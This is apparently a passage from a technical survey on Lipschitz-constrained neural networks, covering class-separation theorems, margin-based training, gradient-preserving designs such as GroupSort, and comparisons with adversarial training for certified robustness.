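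Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant without losing accuracy if the classes are far enough apart. They assume that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score.

Moving x changes its distance to any class by at most the distance moved, so no score changes faster than 1/r. A member of a class scores 0 for that class and at least 2 for every other. As shown earlier, when scores change no faster than 1/r, a gap of 2 between them means that no perturbation smaller than r can change the prediction.

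They also measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm:

| Images | Smallest distance between classes, training images | r (half that distance) | Usual attack radius | r divided by the attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 18 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.5 |

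The figures leave out a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy ones. In all four datasets, the smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class is slightly larger. All the distances are more than twice the attack radius, so the theorem applies to these images. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, so a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.106, or about 9.4, for each score would be enough for perfect accuracy at more than three times the usual attack radius.

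Huster and colleagues prove a similar result for two classes and any ℓp norm. Their function rises to 1 at each example of one class, falls to −1 at each example of the other, and is zero far from both. On CIFAR-10, 95% of examples are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest example of another class, so a classifier could in principle have a guaranteed radius of 2.29 for them.

Both constructions require knowing where every member of each class lies. With only a training set, the classifier of Yang and colleagues amounts to picking the class of the nearest training image. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what a new photograph shows, and Huster and colleagues expect their function to generalise badly. The measured distances also come from finite samples, so the underlying classes could be closer together than measured, although Yang and colleagues argue that images this close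 to another class must be rare if none appear in the test sets. The theorem shows that, on these datasets, the distance between classes doesn't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't show how to train a network that achieves both.

### Training for a large margin and a small constant

Tsuzuku and colleagues include the certificate in the training loss. Before calculating the cross-entropy, they add √2 · cL to the logit of every wrong class, where c is the radius they want to guarantee and L is the current upper bound on the network's constant. If c = 0.1 and L = 10, they add 1.41 to each wrong class's logit. Scaling up all the network's logits doesn't offset this addition, because L and the amount added grow by the same factor. If c is too large, the loss is lowest when the network gives every image the same output.

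For a linear classifier with the two logits w · x/2 and −w · x/2, this is exactly adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks. The constant of the logits is ‖w‖₂/√2, so the head start is c‖w‖₂, the most that an attack of size c can reduce the margin. In a deep network, the head start depends on an upper bound that may be far above the true constant. If it is, the method trains the network to withstand larger changes in its logits than any attack of size c can cause.

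Another approach is to build the network so that its constant can't exceed 1. Liang and Huang object that a small constant can prevent a network from fitting the data. Their example is 1/x between 0.5 and 1, which no function with a constant of 1 can fit well because its slope reaches 4 in magnitude. But a classifier only has to put its logits in the right order, and dividing them all by 4 divides the constant by 4 without changing the order.

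The limit does affect training, because cross-entropy depends on the size of the logits. Multiplying the logits by 10 before calculating the loss affects training in the same way as allowing a Lipschitz constant of 10. *LiST* (2026) treats the temperature as an implicit control on this constant and makes the relationship explicit.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of such networks, separates the design problem of keeping the constant known from the training problem of producing large margins. It describes the losses as ways of allocating a fixed margin budget. Suppose a network has a single output and a constant of 1, and two images of opposite classes are 1 apart. Their outputs can differ by at most 1, so if one is 0.7, the other can't be below −0.3. A larger guaranteed radius around one image therefore means a smaller one around the other.

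Adversarial training distributes robustness differently from a Lipschitz penalty because, to first order, it penalises the average size of the loss gradient over the training images rather than the largest. If 99 images have a gradient norm of 1 and one has a norm of 100, the average is only 1.99. Finlay and colleagues propose a loss with both penalties, using the largest gradient norm in each batch of training images as the Lipschitz penalty.

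### Huster's criticism and the replies

Networks of this kind need an upper bound close to the true constant, and Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that the product of layer norms can't provide one for ReLU networks. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but any ReLU network that computes it has layer norms whose product is at least 2. Their general theorem bounds a quantity they call intrinsic variability, which is the total size of the changes in the output's slope along a straight line, plus the size of the slope at each end. If a network's ℓ∞ layer norms multiply to k, its intrinsic variability is at most 2k.

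The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has a size of 1 at each end, for a total of 4, and k must be at least half of that, or 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten turns has a total of 10 × 2 + 2 = 22, so k must be at least 11, although the constant is still 1. A penalty on the product therefore discourages a network from bending, even where bending would not make it steeper. In their experiments, the guarantees were about equally weak on training and test images, and larger networks or longer training hardly helped. They concluded that the networks were underfitting and called for "universal Lipschitz networks", which could represent any function with a given constant while keeping a tight bound.

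Later designs addressed this by replacing the ReLU. Liang and Huang describe the approach of Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) as combining norm-constrained weights with GroupSort, an activation that preserves the size of gradients. GroupSort sorts the values in small groups of units. To compute |x|, for example, the first layer produces (x, −x), sorting puts the larger value first, and the last layer keeps only that value. Both layers have ℓ∞ norm 1, and sorting never increases the largest entrywise difference between two lists, so the product of the norms gives a bound of 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of |x|.

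*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that the product of layer norms becomes a meaningful certificate in networks whose layers preserve gradient norms, and that most of the necessary weight constraints add little to the training time. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) extended the approach to ImageNet networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their network keeps its weight matrices orthogonal, uses shifts instead of convolutions to move information around the image, and has an activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

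These designs answer the objection about |x|, but the problem remains in networks that use ordinary components. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports a language model with a bound below 10 that correctly predicted 21.2% of the tokens in internet text. Another constrained model matched the 39.4% of an unconstrained one, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴. Its largest activation on a test batch was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model, so the bound is almost certainly far above the model's true Lipschitz constant.

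### Constrained networks compared with adversarial training

Comparisons between the two approaches often set the certified accuracy of one against the accuracy under attack of the other. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the attack radius. *LiST* points out that a network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. If a constrained network has 50% certified accuracy and an adversarially trained one has 60% accuracy under attack, either could be more robust. The constrained network's true robust accuracy might be 58%, and a stronger attack might lower the other network's figure to 55%.

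The constant also has to be measured in the same norm as the attack. The network with limited ℓ2 norms that did so badly in Liang and Huang's test faced an ℓ∞ attack.

The 2025 linearity-grafting paper comes closer to a fair test because it certifies all its networks in the ℓ∞ norm. The grafted network had a smaller local constant than the adversarially trained one, more certified robustness and less clean accuracy. Part of the gain in certified robustness may come from easier verification, since replacing ReLUs with linear functions leaves fewer undecided units.

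Newhouse and colleagues instead trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 to matching clean accuracy, about 45%. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.2 for one network and 7,618.8 for the other. Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound stayed more accurate as the attack radius grew. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but fell more slowly, as expected from a network with smaller margins and a much smaller constant.

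Their bounds use a norm that averages over a vector's entries instead of summing over them. With 3,072 pixel values and ten logits, these bounds correspond to ℓ2 bounds of about 0.87 and 435, ignoring any rescaling of the pixels. To guarantee an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the first network needs a margin of 0.6 and the second needs one of 307. The comparison supports the case for small constants, but the two networks were also trained with different optimisers, and neither used adversarial training. An accuracy of 45% is only just over half of what adversarially trained convolutional networks achieve on clean CIFAR-10 images.

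Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks on ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 1. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.66/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1. The certificate therefore covers only ℓ∞ attacks smaller than about 0.66/255, far below the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have attacked both a Lipschitz-constrained network and an adversarially trained network of the same design, in the same norm and at the same radius. Without that comparison, it's hard to say which approach gives more robustness for a given loss of clean accuracy.

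That loss probably depends heavily on the images. When Khan and colleagues raised the weight of their Lipschitz penalty from 1 to 100, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette-160, a small set of ImageNet photographs. Even at a weight of 10, 95% of the sampled pairs of CIFAR-10 images violated the limit they set, compared with 25% on MNIST. The average ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, 2.5 times the target of 0.032. Their penalty acts on the network's internal representation and uses random noise, so a network designed to have a small constant might lose less accuracy.
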